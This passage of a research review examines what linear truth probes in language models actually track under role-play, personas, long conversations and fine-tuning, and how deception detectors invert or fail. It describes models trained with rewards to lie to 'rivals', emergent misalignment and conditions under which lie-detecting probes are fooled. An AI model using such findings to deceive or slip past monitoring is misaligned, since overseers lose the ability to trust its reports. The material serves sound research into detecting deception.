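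Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer partly by how well the probe did on generic questions inside the test conversations, which may have made the generic results look a little steadier than they are. However, the pattern was similar from about layer 24 onwards.

Whether Gemma had written its replies itself made little difference to the reversal. When the researchers held the consciousness conversation live with Gemma, keeping the user's side nearly the same, the scores reversed much as they had with the replayed script. In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the scores swung back and forth depending on which side the model was speaking for.

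In another test, Lampinen and colleagues added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation. The user says that the assistant has been under evaluation and asks it to review its replies, and the assistant criticises them. The added exchange moved the topic margin considerably back towards the correct answers, but not above zero. It also lowered the margin on generic questions, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly. They had not expected this drop and guessed that criticising itself makes the model less confident.

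The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter one. The smallest model may be worse at using a long context, but these results are no reason to expect larger models to avoid the problem. CCS, which is trained without labels, did worse than the probe trained with labels. Of 100 CCS runs, the researchers kept the 70 that classified at least 90% of held-out generic questions correctly when there was no prior conversation. After a long conversation, many of those 70 fell below chance even on generic questions.

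For the topic questions, these results show that the probe doesn't track real-world truth or default belief. Like other inversions, they don't show whether it tracks frame truth or something else, such as likelihood. Training on opposite day should make the probe less sensitive to the likely answer, but that training covered only one explicit instruction to reverse everything, so the probe could still respond to the subtler pressure of a conversation.

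### Stories, and questions from outside them

Openly fictional stories changed the scores far less than the conversations did. In these tests, the user asks for a science-fiction story and the assistant's reply is the story. One story is about a civilisation inside the Sun. The other is about a language model that becomes conscious and has the same name as the model under test. Lampinen and colleagues then asked topic questions as before. The scores barely moved after the Sun story and moved somewhat more after the story about the conscious model.

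This is useful evidence because the false material appeared in the assistant's own turn, as it did in the conversations. Neither repeating false claims nor placing them in the assistant's words is enough to reverse the probe. These results suggest, but do not establish, that the probe still tracks real-world truth when the model recognises fiction.

However, the questions came from outside the story. Once the story is over, the user is talking to the ordinary assistant again, so a question about whether anyone lives inside the Sun is about the real Sun. Probes for real-world truth and for frame truth should both score "No" higher, since the story no longer supplies the frame. If one character in the story asked another the same question, the real-world probe would still score "No" higher as the reply, but the frame-truth probe would score "Yes" higher. Lampinen and colleagues did not test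 this.

Their conversations come closer to asking questions from inside the fiction, since the user keeps talking to the character who believes in chakras and nothing marks the end of the role. The conversations may have had more effect than the stories because they weren't labelled as fiction, or because the questions came while the assistant was still in the role. Adding an exchange in which the assistant criticises itself partly ended the role and partly restored the scores, which suggests that the second factor matters. There were also only two stories, and they had fewer turns than the conversations.

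A measure that does not involve truth shows a similar contrast. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses a direction in activation space to measure how far a model has moved from its usual assistant character toward other characters. In 100 simulated conversations on each kind of subject, with GPT-5 as the user and Qwen 3 32B as the assistant, Qwen stayed close to its assistant character while helping with code or writing. It drifted furthest in conversations resembling therapy and in philosophical ones about AI self-awareness. Long conversations about a model's consciousness therefore seem to move it away from its assistant character more than requests for a story do.

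### Historical characters with false beliefs

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, chose 15 characters whose views are fairly well known. Ten were historical people, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five were general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, a language model wrote 120 false claims that the character would probably have believed and 120 false claims on matching topics that the character would have rejected. The claims Darwin would probably have believed include "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", about a substance that nineteenth-century physicists thought filled space. Because all the claims are false, a probe for real-world truth should score both groups similarly, while a probe for frame truth should score the believed claims higher.

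The main model was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The probe was a logistic regression trained on Marks and Tegmark's plain factual statements, without any chat formatting. Sturgeon and colleagues placed each claim in the user's turn and read the activation at its last token. They reported the results in two ways. The protection gap is the change in score for believed claims, compared with no persona, minus the change for rejected claims. The other measure puts each score s on a calibrated scale:

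c = (s − m_false) / (m_true − m_false)

Here m_false and m_true are the average scores of false and true reference statements, so c is 0 for an average false statement and 1 for an average true one. If those averages are −2 and 2, a claim that scores −1 has a c of 0.25. The lift is the change in c that an intervention causes.

The researchers compared four ways of producing a character. A system prompt describes the person's identity, era and manner. In-context examples are up to 32 questions with biographical answers that never give the name. Fine-tuning trains the model on 300 replies in character. In character training, the researchers write a short account of the character's voice and worldview, train the model to prefer replies that fit it, and then train it on self-descriptions written as the character. For comparison, they included emergent misalignment, in which narrow training produces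 broadly bad conduct. Their main examples were models trained on bad medical advice.

Sturgeon and colleagues also tested behaviour. They wrote a false claim into the model's reply and then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a follow-up question whose answer depends on the claim. These are the figures for Llama:

| Method | Protection gap (raw score) | Lift (calibrated) | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
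|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context examples | +0.46 | – | – | – |
| System prompt | +0.86 | – | – | – |
| Fine-tuning | +0.93 | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.56 | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | – | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The model identified itself as the character every time with the system prompt, in 98% of cases after fine-tuning, and in about 50% with in-context examples. Even so, fine-tuning on a character raised the probe's scores for that character's false beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43. True claims that the character would also have accepted scored 0.86. The false beliefs must therefore have scored about 0.38 before fine-tuning, so the probe apparently rates plausible old theories well above ordinary falsehoods even when the model has not been asked to play a role.

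The protection gaps look larger, but "protection" here means falling by less. At layer 30, the system prompt lowered the average score of every kind of statement:

| Kind of statement | Change in raw score |
|---|---|
| False, and the character would have believed it | −0.91 |
| False, and the character would have rejected it | −1.88 |
| True, and the character would have accepted it | −1.61 |
| Simple facts true in any period | −2.38 |

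Much of the gap doesn't depend on the particular character. In another comparison at layer 30, biographical examples about the right person gave a gap of 0.88, examples about other people gave 0.67, and ordinary encyclopedia facts gave about 0.33. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, only examples about the right person gave a positive gap. There is therefore fairly weak evidence that Llama's scores follow what Darwin in particular believed.

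The behavioural results suggest that the model is not strongly committed to the character's false beliefs. After fine-tuning, it often withdrew the claim while staying in character. The instructions for Darwin describe him as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty, but modesty cannot explain why the fine-tuned models defended false claims only 14% of the time, since they defended true claims 65% of the time under the same challenge. They were also more likely to defend claims with higher probe scores. The rate rose from about 7% for claims one standard deviation below the average score to 27% for claims one standard deviation above it.

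### Character training and emergent misalignment

Character training changed behaviour much more than ordinary fine-tuning did, but its effect on the probe depends on how it is measured. The lift of 0.12 may not be comparable with the 0.05 for fine-tuning, because Sturgeon and colleagues elsewhere report 0.12 as the difference between believed and rejected claims at layer 30. At layer 56, that difference was 0.20 for character training with a probe retrained on the new model, and slightly negative for ordinary fine-tuning. With the frozen probe from the original model, the difference for character training was only 0.04.

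The frozen probe did worse partly because the truth direction had rotated. The cosine between the old and new directions averaged 0.40. When the researchers kept the old direction but recalculated the averages that define 0 and 1, the difference rose to 0.39. They conclude that the activations moved towards "true" along the original direction. This is plausible, but the measure ranges from 0.04 to 0.39 depending on the calibration, so it is a poor guide to the size of the effect. The models' behaviour is clearer evidence, since the character-trained models denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original did.

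The lift and the behavioural rates for emergent misalignment cover different sets of statements. The lift of 0.28 is for the two categories, out of thirteen, with the largest lifts: denials of historical atrocities and praise for those responsible. Averaged over all thirteen, the lift was about 0.11, and for plain factual controls it was 0.01. The behavioural rates cover all thirteen categories and were high even for the controls. The models had become generally more inclined to stand by what they had said, although on Llama they defended falsehoods more often than truths (56% against 35%).

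Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a model to play Ada Lovelace, using as many examples as they used for the misaligned model. With about 7,000 examples each, the lift on Llama was 0.17 for the Lovelace model and 0.44 for the misaligned model. The amount of training therefore doesn't explain the difference, but the kind of statement still might.

### Why the two results differ

The two studies conflict partly because they use different measures. Lampinen and colleagues compare the true and false answers to the same question. Sturgeon and colleagues report the lift and the protection gap, which track only false claims. If a role left a false claim's score at 0.4 and lowered the matching true claim's score from 0.9 to 0.2, the lift would be zero even though the false claim now ranked above the true one.

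The published averages show some movement of this kind. At layer 30, the distance between true claims the character would accept and false ones it would believe shrank by 0.70 with the system prompt and by 1.34 with 32 in-context examples. Other averages in the paper suggest that the distance began at about 1.5. These figures are weak evidence, because the probe fell to chance between layers 24 and 30 when plain statements appeared in a chat format. They still suggest that role-play can change a ranking far more than a lift of 0.05 implies. But neither these figures nor the calibrated averages of 0.86 and 0.43 after fine-tuning show a reversal, so the choice of measure cannot explain the whole disagreement.

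Another possibility is that a probe responds differently to the user's words and the assistant's. When a user tells an assistant playing Darwin that aether carries light, the character isn't asserting the claim, as he would be if it were in the assistant's turn. Sturgeon and colleagues repeated their scoring with the claims in the assistant's turn and report no significant change. The story tests also put the answers in the assistant's turn, and the scores didn't reverse. The turn in which a claim appears may still contribute to a reversal, but it doesn't cause one by itself.

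The studies also used different models, and von Klinski and colleagues provide a partial check. They tested the same kinds of probe on Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, placing true and false answers in the assistant's turn under prompts for anti-factual personas, such as the Ptolemaic astronomer. A probe trained on plain statements reached an AUROC of 0.61 on Llama and 0.82 on Gemma. Their own probe, which they had also trained on questions with instructions to answer falsely, reached 0.98 on Llama and 0.90 on Gemma. Neither probe inverted on either model, and neither model had the higher AUROC with both probes. This makes model family an unlikely explanation, although nobody has replayed the long conversations with Llama.

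The subject of the questions clearly matters. In Lampinen and colleagues' study, with the model and the probe held fixed, the same conversation reversed the probe's results on questions about its topic but not on general facts. In Sturgeon and colleagues' study, about half the claims concerned the character's own field and half were general beliefs of the period, and the main results combine them. Separate results for the two halves would be informative but still wouldn't match Lampinen and colleagues' comparison, because a claim can be in Darwin's field without having come up in the prompt. In the chakras conversation, the assistant had already asserted claims of the kind the test questions asked about.

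The most likely explanation is therefore that a probe reverses when earlier turns have committed the speaker to a view, and that a description of the speaker has a weaker effect. Results on Gemma fit this. Von Klinski and colleagues' probe held up under a short persona prompt, while Lampinen and colleagues' probe reversed after a long conversation, even though both had been trained to withstand instructions to answer falsely. But the probes read different tokens, and one study used full sentences while the other used single words, which could also explain the different results.

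Existing data cannot separate the effect of the role from the effect of an earlier commitment. A direct test would give Llama the same description of Darwin in two conversations, one about aether and one about barnacles, and then score the claim that aether carries light and its denial in both the user's and the assistant's turns. If the ranking of the two statements reversed only in the conversation about aether, the cause would be the earlier commitment and not the role.

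### Playing a part or changing a belief

Even a clear reversal would not settle how to describe what the model is doing. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that a chatbot has no beliefs in the literal sense. In this account, the opening prompt describes a character, and the model continues the text as that character would. The character changes as the conversation adds to or overwrites that description. The helpful assistant is also a character, so the model has no "true authentic voice" underneath.

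"Role play with large language models" compares the way a chatbot plays a character to a game of twenty questions. If a user asks a chatbot to think of an object and answer questions about it, the chatbot does not settle on one. Its answers are consistent with each other, but if the user regenerates the final reply, it may name a different object that fits them equally well. Similarly, the model does not commit to a single character at the start of a conversation. It keeps open a range of characters that fit the text so far, and each exchange narrows the range.

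This account fits Lampinen and colleagues' results well, and they favour it (Shanahan is an author of both papers). It explains why a script written by another model works as well as a live conversation, and why the scores flip during the argument. It also explains why the scores for general facts stay correct, since someone who believes in chakras can agree that sound does not travel through a vacuum.

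Shanahan and colleagues' account of role-play fits Sturgeon and colleagues' results less neatly. Sturgeon and colleagues describe the fine-tuned model as "playing a character it knows it is playing", which credits the model with a view separate from the character's. Shanahan and colleagues deny that a model literally has such a view, though they take no position on how it represents its characters internally. A model could track real-world truth while playing Darwin simply because this helps it predict text. Shanahan and colleagues also wrote mainly about models before any assistant training, and they say such training may blur the distinction between the model and its characters.

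Alternatively, a conversation might change what the model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that a prompt sometimes appears to do this. A model that contradicts what it said in another context might then be honest both times. If so, an inverted probe could correctly reflect the model's current belief, and scoring it against the old belief would be a mistake.

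Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) offer behavioural evidence for this view in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked models for their positions, had them debate or read, and asked again. After ten rounds of debate on moral and safety questions, GPT-5's stated position had shifted in 54.7% of cases and its choice of action in 40.6%. After Grok 4 read long political texts, the figures were 27.2% and 23.3%.

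A change in a model's actions may still be role-play, although it seems to go deeper than a change in what the model says. Characters act as well as speak, and Shanahan and colleagues warn that a role-playing model with access to email could do real harm. In the debates, the researchers assigned each model a side, so some of the shift may come from staying in that role. Because the reading task assigned no side, it is better evidence of a change in belief, though its effects were generally smaller. Geng and colleagues define belief by what a model says and does, so their results don't show whether a truth probe's output would have changed too.

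The argument between two copies is hard to reconcile with a change in belief, because someone who is persuaded does not change back each time the other side speaks. The explanation that the model represents two speakers with different beliefs is close to the role-play account. Emergent misalignment is a better candidate for a lasting change, because it needs no prompt describing a character. The evidence from character training is less clear. Sturgeon and colleagues kept the character's system prompt in place during their tests, so their results don't show what those models would output or represent outside the role.

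The two accounts may also move closer as models gain tools. Shanahan's later *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) allows that talk of belief becomes more literal when a system can consult the outside world. A model playing the Ptolemaic astronomer could then look up the planets' positions, and researchers could see whether the evidence changes what it plans to do as well as what it says.

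## Tests in which real-world truth and its rivals disagree

A probe whose ranking inverts under the Ptolemaic astronomer prompt could be following frame truth, the prescribed answer or likelihood. Researchers distinguish these targets by building cases where they disagree with each other, or at least with real-world truth, and checking which one the ranking follows.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to make a particular mistake when it named Bob. In addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. They trained probes only on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer and the model's output agree, and tested them on questions where Bob's answer is wrong. Probes in the middle layers mostly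 matched the correct answer, while those in later layers sometimes matched the model's output.

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, found a sharper change when they told Llama-2-70b-chat either to be honest or to lie about simple facts. They trained probes on attention heads under one instruction and tested them under the other. Up to about layer 23, many probes were around 90% accurate, but in later layers accuracy fell as low as 10%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the model first estimates whether a statement is true and then reverses the result to lie.

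### One probe with two names

Jayabahu explains why a probe can reverse like this even if the model still represents the truth. In the game with the access flag, the model should tell allies the flag's value and tell rivals the opposite. If a researcher trains a probe only on allies, labeling each trial by the flag gives the same labels as labeling it by the prescribed answer. The activations are also the same, so both labelings produce the same probe, and nothing in the training data determines whether to call it a truth probe or a prescribed-answer probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

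For rivals, the two labels are always opposites. Suppose the probe gives these scores to four rival trials:

| Rival trial | Flag | Prescribed answer | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

A good truth probe would score A and B above C and D. This one does so in one of the four pairs (A above D), so its AUROC against the flag is 0.25. A good probe for the prescribed answer would score C and D above A and B, which this one does in the other three pairs, for an AUROC of 0.75. Each pair that counts in favour of one reading counts against the other, and a tie counts as half for each. Therefore, whatever the scores are,

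AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1 − AUROC(truth)

A supposed truth probe that scores close to 0 on a lying model is therefore a nearly perfect probe for the prescribed answer. Its low score does not show that information about the truth is hidden in the model or missing from it.

### Training on allies and rivals together

The remedy is to train the probe on data that includes cases where the labels disagree. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite, until it answered every rival falsely. The model replied with one of two letters, and the prompt changed their meanings from trial to trial so that a probe could not succeed by predicting the letter. Jayabahu then trained one probe on allies alone and another on both allies and rivals, labelling every trial by the flag. At the final layer, the first probe had an AUROC of 0.006 on new rival trials,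 and the second had 1.000.

Other models gave these results, also at the final layer:

| Model | Source of the deception | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on allies | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | rewards | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | instructions | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | instructions | 80% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
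| Llama-3.1-8B, always gives rivals the same value | rewards | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, always gives rivals the same value | rewards | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The models in the bottom two rows tell rivals the same value whatever the flag is, so about half of their answers are false. The prescribed answer is still the opposite of the flag, so a probe that tracked it should invert here too, but neither ally-trained probe did. This suggests that the inverted probes in the other rows follow the answer the model is about to give, not the prescribed one. Jayabahu does not report a direct comparison of the two, which would need trials where the model breaks the rules of the game.

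As in the two earlier studies, the reversal appeared in later layers. In one of the three Gemma runs trained with rewards, the ally-trained probe scored perfectly in earlier layers, then dropped to 0.354 at layer 26 of 42 and to 0.008 at layer 27. Probing at an earlier layer would have avoided the problem, but a researcher with only ally trials could not have known that.

The 1.000 score has two limitations. The probe trained on both roles had about 700 examples, twice as many as the other probe, and Jayabahu did not compare the two probes with equal amounts of data. It also needed labelled examples of deception, which a safety team may not have for a model it hasn't yet caught lying.

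Most importantly, the prompt stated the flag's value, so the probe may have read a copy of it. Jayabahu partly addressed this with a version in which the model has to work out the value. For example, the prompt might state that queue P holds 74 items, that queue Q holds 21, and that the flag is 1 if P holds fewer. In a Gemma-2-9B model told to deceive rivals, the accuracy of the probe trained on both roles stayed at chance up to layer 16 and was perfect from layer 24, whereas a stated flag was already readable at layer 4. This suggests the probe was probably not copying a word from the prompt. But the model lied to only about 55% of rivals and gave allies the right answer only 73% of the time, so the result may not hold for a model that lies reliably.

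The flag exists only in the prompt, so the game can show whether a probe tracks a fact or the answer the model should give, but not whether it tracks the story or the real world.

### Frozen and refitted probes

Studies that compare prompts often train a new probe for each one. Jayabahu shows that this can create differences that do not appear with a single frozen probe. Jayabahu tested 15 wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals on the same Llama-3.1-8B model and trained the frozen probe on one of them. On the other 14, the AUROC of the refitted probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while that of the frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000.

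For one wording, the refitted and frozen probes both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so no check on allies could have distinguished them. On the same rival trials, however, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. How often the model lied does not explain why the refitted probes' scores varied so much between wordings. Two wordings led it to lie to rivals almost equally often (80.3% and 80.5% of the time), but their refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

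A frozen probe can also mislead. When Jayabahu applied probes trained on both roles with a stated flag to the version with an inferred value, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Researchers who report only one kind of probe can therefore mistake a change in the probe for a change in the model, or the reverse. Jayabahu recommends reporting both.

### Personas that contradict the facts

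Von Klinski and colleagues tested probes on questions about the actual world, using system prompts they wrote for 15 personas who reject basic facts. Five are types of people who exist today, such as a flat-earther and an astrologer. Five come from fictional worlds, including those of *Harry Potter*, *Star Trek* and Orwell's *1984*, and five are historical, such as a Ptolemaic astronomer and a medieval physician. Each prompt describes its persona but does not tell the model how to answer.

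Each persona has about 100 yes-or-no questions on which its view conflicts with the facts. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B answered each question in a short sentence, once as a helpful assistant and once as the persona. The researchers kept a question only if all three models gave the correct answer as the assistant and clearly contradicted it as the persona. This left 1,486 questions and 8,916 responses. The models wrote the false answers themselves, so the responses show what each model would say in the role. Sturgeon and colleagues instead supplied the claims, which may not match what a model would say.

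In the easier test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it, so true answers always follow the assistant prompt and false ones follow a persona prompt. A probe can therefore succeed just by telling the prompts apart. In the harder test, both answers follow the persona prompt. For example, the conspiracy theorist prompt precedes one reply saying that the Moon landing was real and another saying that the government filmed it in Hollywood. A probe should now favour the true reply only if it tracks real-world truth or default belief.

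The researchers compared eight kinds of probe from earlier work. One, from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), reads the activations while the model answers that question about its previous reply. The table gives the AUROC on Llama for six earlier probes and a new one. The last three columns are for separate tests, explained below.

| What the probe was trained on | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the persona prompt | Likelihood test | Persona-belief test | Compliance test |
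|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain facts | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Plain facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
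| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the earlier probes did well on the easier test, but two of those in the table inverted when both answers followed the persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues also put both answers after the assistant prompt, where one of them is again an answer the model would not have given, and the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991. Inserting such an answer therefore does not by itself explain the inversions.

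The probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions fell from 0.862 to 0.438. Its training examples are all true statements, so their labels record only which instruction came before them. Jayabahu built a similar probe for the flag game, using inserted replies that mention no value, so they cannot be lies. The probe still distinguished the two instructions, with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.95 on new trials and new wordings. A high score in such a test is therefore not evidence that the probe detects lying.

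### Separating likelihood, persona belief and compliance

Since the persona prompt sets three rivals against the truth together, von Klinski and colleagues built three further tests to examine them individually:

| Test | Example | True answer | False answer | What favours the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | "Is 11 a prime number?", after 16 rounds in which wrong answers earn points | Yes | No | The model is almost certain to give it |
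| Persona belief | 7 × 6, asked of a model playing Nora | 42 | 13 | Nora privately believes it |
| Compliance | 7 + 6, with an instruction to put the answer in square brackets | (13) | [11] | It follows the instruction |

The compliance test was the hardest. All six earlier probes in the table scored below 0.4, so they ranked a wrong answer in the correct format above a right answer in the wrong format. Models are trained both to be truthful and to follow instructions, and von Klinski and colleagues conclude that the probes did not separate truthfulness from instruction-following.

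The likelihood test is harder to interpret. Wrong answers earn points, so the false answer is arguably prescribed as well as likely, and a probe that fails could be tracking either likelihood or what the prompt prescribes. A probe could also pass by comparing the reply with a line in the example prompt, headed "Factual assessment", that states the correct answer. As in the flag game, a high score may show only that the activations carry a fact copied from the prompt.

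On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000 for likelihood, 1.000 for persona belief and 0.990 for compliance, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues take this as a sign of further confounders that the tests do not cover. One candidate, which nobody has tested, is sincerity within the role. A flat-earther is lying when he says that the Earth is round and sincere when he says that it is flat, so a probe that tracked sincerity within the role would invert under the persona prompts. It might still pass the Nora test, because the model may not adopt her view when the prompt leaves her answer open.

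### A probe trained on answers that break instructions

The new probe uses the same remedy as Jayabahu's mixed training. Von Klinski and colleagues began with plain facts and their negations in chat format, then added questions for which the system prompt requires the wrong answer. For example, the system prompt requires the answer "No" to everything, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both "Yes", labelled true, and "No", labelled false. In these examples, the false answer follows the instruction and gets over 99% of the probability the model assigns to the two answers.

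Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that this probe's perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are not surprising, because they designed the training data to separate truth from both. The persona results are better evidence, since the training data contain no personas. When both answers came after the persona prompt, the new probe did as well on Gemma 4 (0.988) as on Llama, and somewhat worse on Gemma 3.

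The added questions account for only part of the improvement. The original probe for plain facts, which reads the last word of a statement, scored 0.607 on Llama. Reading the marker that ends the assistant's turn instead raised the score to 0.898 with the same facts, and putting the facts in chat format made little difference (0.885). Adding the instruction-breaking questions raised it to 0.976. These questions helped most on the compliance test, where the score rose from 0.105 to 1.000. On Gemma 4, they also made much more difference with the personas, because the probe trained only on chat-format facts scored just 0.215 there.

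Fictional personas were the hardest for the new probe. On Llama, its lowest scores under the persona prompt were 0.892 for the British wizard from *Harry Potter* and 0.894 for the *Star Trek* citizen. On Gemma 3, the wizard's score was 0.693. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that training data describe these worlds so fully that models mix facts about them with facts about the real world. This fits the earlier argument that a model should develop a marker for frame truth wherever it has learned enough of a worldview to predict claims within it. But the pattern depends on a few personas. The probe scored 0.997 on Llama for another fictional persona, a governor in a world where the Nazis won the war.

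Even when the true and false answers share a prompt, they also differ in voice, because the assistant wrote all the true ones and the persona wrote all the false ones. For example, the true reply about the Moon landing appeals to "overwhelming evidence and expert consensus", while the false one begins "It's obvious". A probe could partly rely on such phrasing.

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) showed that this is a real risk for some lie detectors. It examined the reply "I do not know the answer," which is a lie if the model has shown elsewhere that it does know, and honest otherwise. The words are identical in both cases. The study tested directions from the average activation in honest roles to the average in deceptive ones. In Llama 3.3 70B, the three main directions scored between 0.712 and 0.721 at telling the lies from the honest denials, no better than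 the best random directions (0.733). One of the three, tested on a wider set of replies, flagged 88% of the lies but also 95% of the honest denials.

Al Zami and colleagues did better with a direction found by comparing questions the model can answer with questions nobody can, each followed by the same scripted denial. It scored 0.793 on Llama and 0.840 on Mistral, above the random range for each. It was barely above the range on Qwen, and it was not above the range on Gemma, which had only 34 lies to test. The lies and honest denials answer different questions, so some of the difference between them may come from the subject matter.

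The new probe is less likely to depend on voice, because its training data contain only plain statements and one-word answers. A direct check would be to have the flat-earther give both the true and the false answer in the same excited tone and score them again.

### When the model itself is wrong

In von Klinski and colleagues' data, the model's default belief always agrees with the facts, so a probe that passes their tests could be tracking either one. Separating the two requires questions on which the model is mistaken.

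Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected such cases from four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered questions in mathematics and about film actors eight times. Lu picked one correct and one incorrect answer to each question and then asked the same model, in a separate turn, whether it believed the answer was correct. Keeping only confident judgements gives four groups:

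| | Model accepts the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | A | B |
| Incorrect answer | C | D |

A probe for real-world truth should score B above C, while a probe for the model's own judgement should do the reverse. Lu trained mass-mean probes on one subject, using only correctness labels, and tested them on the other. In all eight tests, the probes ranked C above B more often than not, with AUROCs between 0.567 and 0.874. The probes therefore followed the model's judgement, even though their training labels recorded the facts.

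Lu then tried to separate the two signals, writing μ for the average activation in each group:

θ(judgement) = ½[(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)]

θ(correctness) = ½[(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)]

The judgement direction compares accepted with rejected answers while holding correctness fixed, and the correctness direction compares correct with incorrect answers while holding acceptance fixed. In all eight tests on B and C in the new subject, the judgement direction ranked accepted answers above rejected ones (0.572 to 0.928), and the correctness direction ranked correct answers below incorrect ones (0.167 to 0.441). Even a direction built to isolate correctness tended to follow the model's judgement once the subject changed.

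These cases are unusual, because Lu used only questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong and then judged with confidence. The model may also accept an answer partly because it has just written it. The study did not include the probe from von Klinski and colleagues or any personas. Still, it makes default belief the better description of what a successful truth probe tracks. A probe that tracks default belief is more useful than one that tracks real-world truth for checking whether a model is only playing a part, because the model's own view matters for that question even when it is mistaken. The same probe would tend to repeat the model's errors if someone used it to check facts.

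So far, the persona tests support this description only for simple questions, in single exchanges, where the default belief is correct. Lampinen and colleagues' similarly trained probe inverted in long conversations. The measure of default belief is also narrow. Cooney and colleagues note that different beliefs can lead to the same behaviour, and recommend checking that a belief persists across several contexts. Von Klinski and colleagues sampled all five answers after the same assistant prompt, so their procedure would not detect whether a model answers differently while writing code or planning a trip. If it did, it would be unclear which answer a probe should match.

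## Interventions along the truth direction

The probe results show that activations contain information about truth, but not that the model uses this information when it answers. *Representation Without Control* (2026) points out that information may be readable in a model's activations without causally affecting its output.

To test whether a model uses a truth direction, researchers shift its activations along that direction. At a chosen layer and token position, they replace the activation h with h + a·v, where v is the direction and a sets the size of the shift. The later layers then run as usual. If a shift towards "true" makes the model treat a false statement as true, the later layers must respond to something that lies along v.

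The best direction for reading a property is often a poor one for changing it. Suppose an activation has two numbers, x₁ = t + n and x₂ = n, where t is truth and n is an unrelated feature such as formality. The probe x₁ − x₂ recovers t perfectly. But true and false statements differ on average only in x₁, while a push along the probe's direction, (1, −1), changes x₂ as much as x₁. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this effect in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They scaled the pushes to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. On questions about common misconceptions, the direction that best separated true from false answers shifted the model's preference only 21% to 64% as much as the difference between their average activations did.

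### Making false statements count as true

Marks and Tegmark gave Llama-2 models two correctly labelled Spanish vocabulary statements, then a third followed by "This statement is:". They added the probe's direction to the activations over the third statement's last word and full stop. They scaled the direction so that adding it to the average false statement's activations would give the same probe score as the average true statement.

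They report the effect as a share of the gap between true and false statements. Suppose the probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE averages 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones. If the push raises the average for false statements to 0.59, the effect is (0.59 + 0.6) / (0.8 + 0.6) = 0.85. An effect of 1 means the push raises the average for false statements to the normal average for true ones.

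| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negated cities, mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negated cities, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Number comparisons, mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text, mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

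The first row is strong evidence that the model uses the truth direction, since a direction learned from cities controlled answers about Spanish words. The third row shows that a direction can classify statements accurately but have much less effect on the model's answers. In the 13B model, probes trained on the number comparisons had classified nearly all the Spanish statements correctly, but pushing a false statement along the mass-mean direction closed only about a quarter of the gap.

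The last row is a problem for any claim about truth. Its direction had a large effect even though it comes from text with no truth value, in which the last word is either likely or unlikely. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in the Spanish statements, but they do not fully explain the result. What is true in a story is usually also the likely continuation, so the same confound would be hard to remove there.

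### Moving a premise

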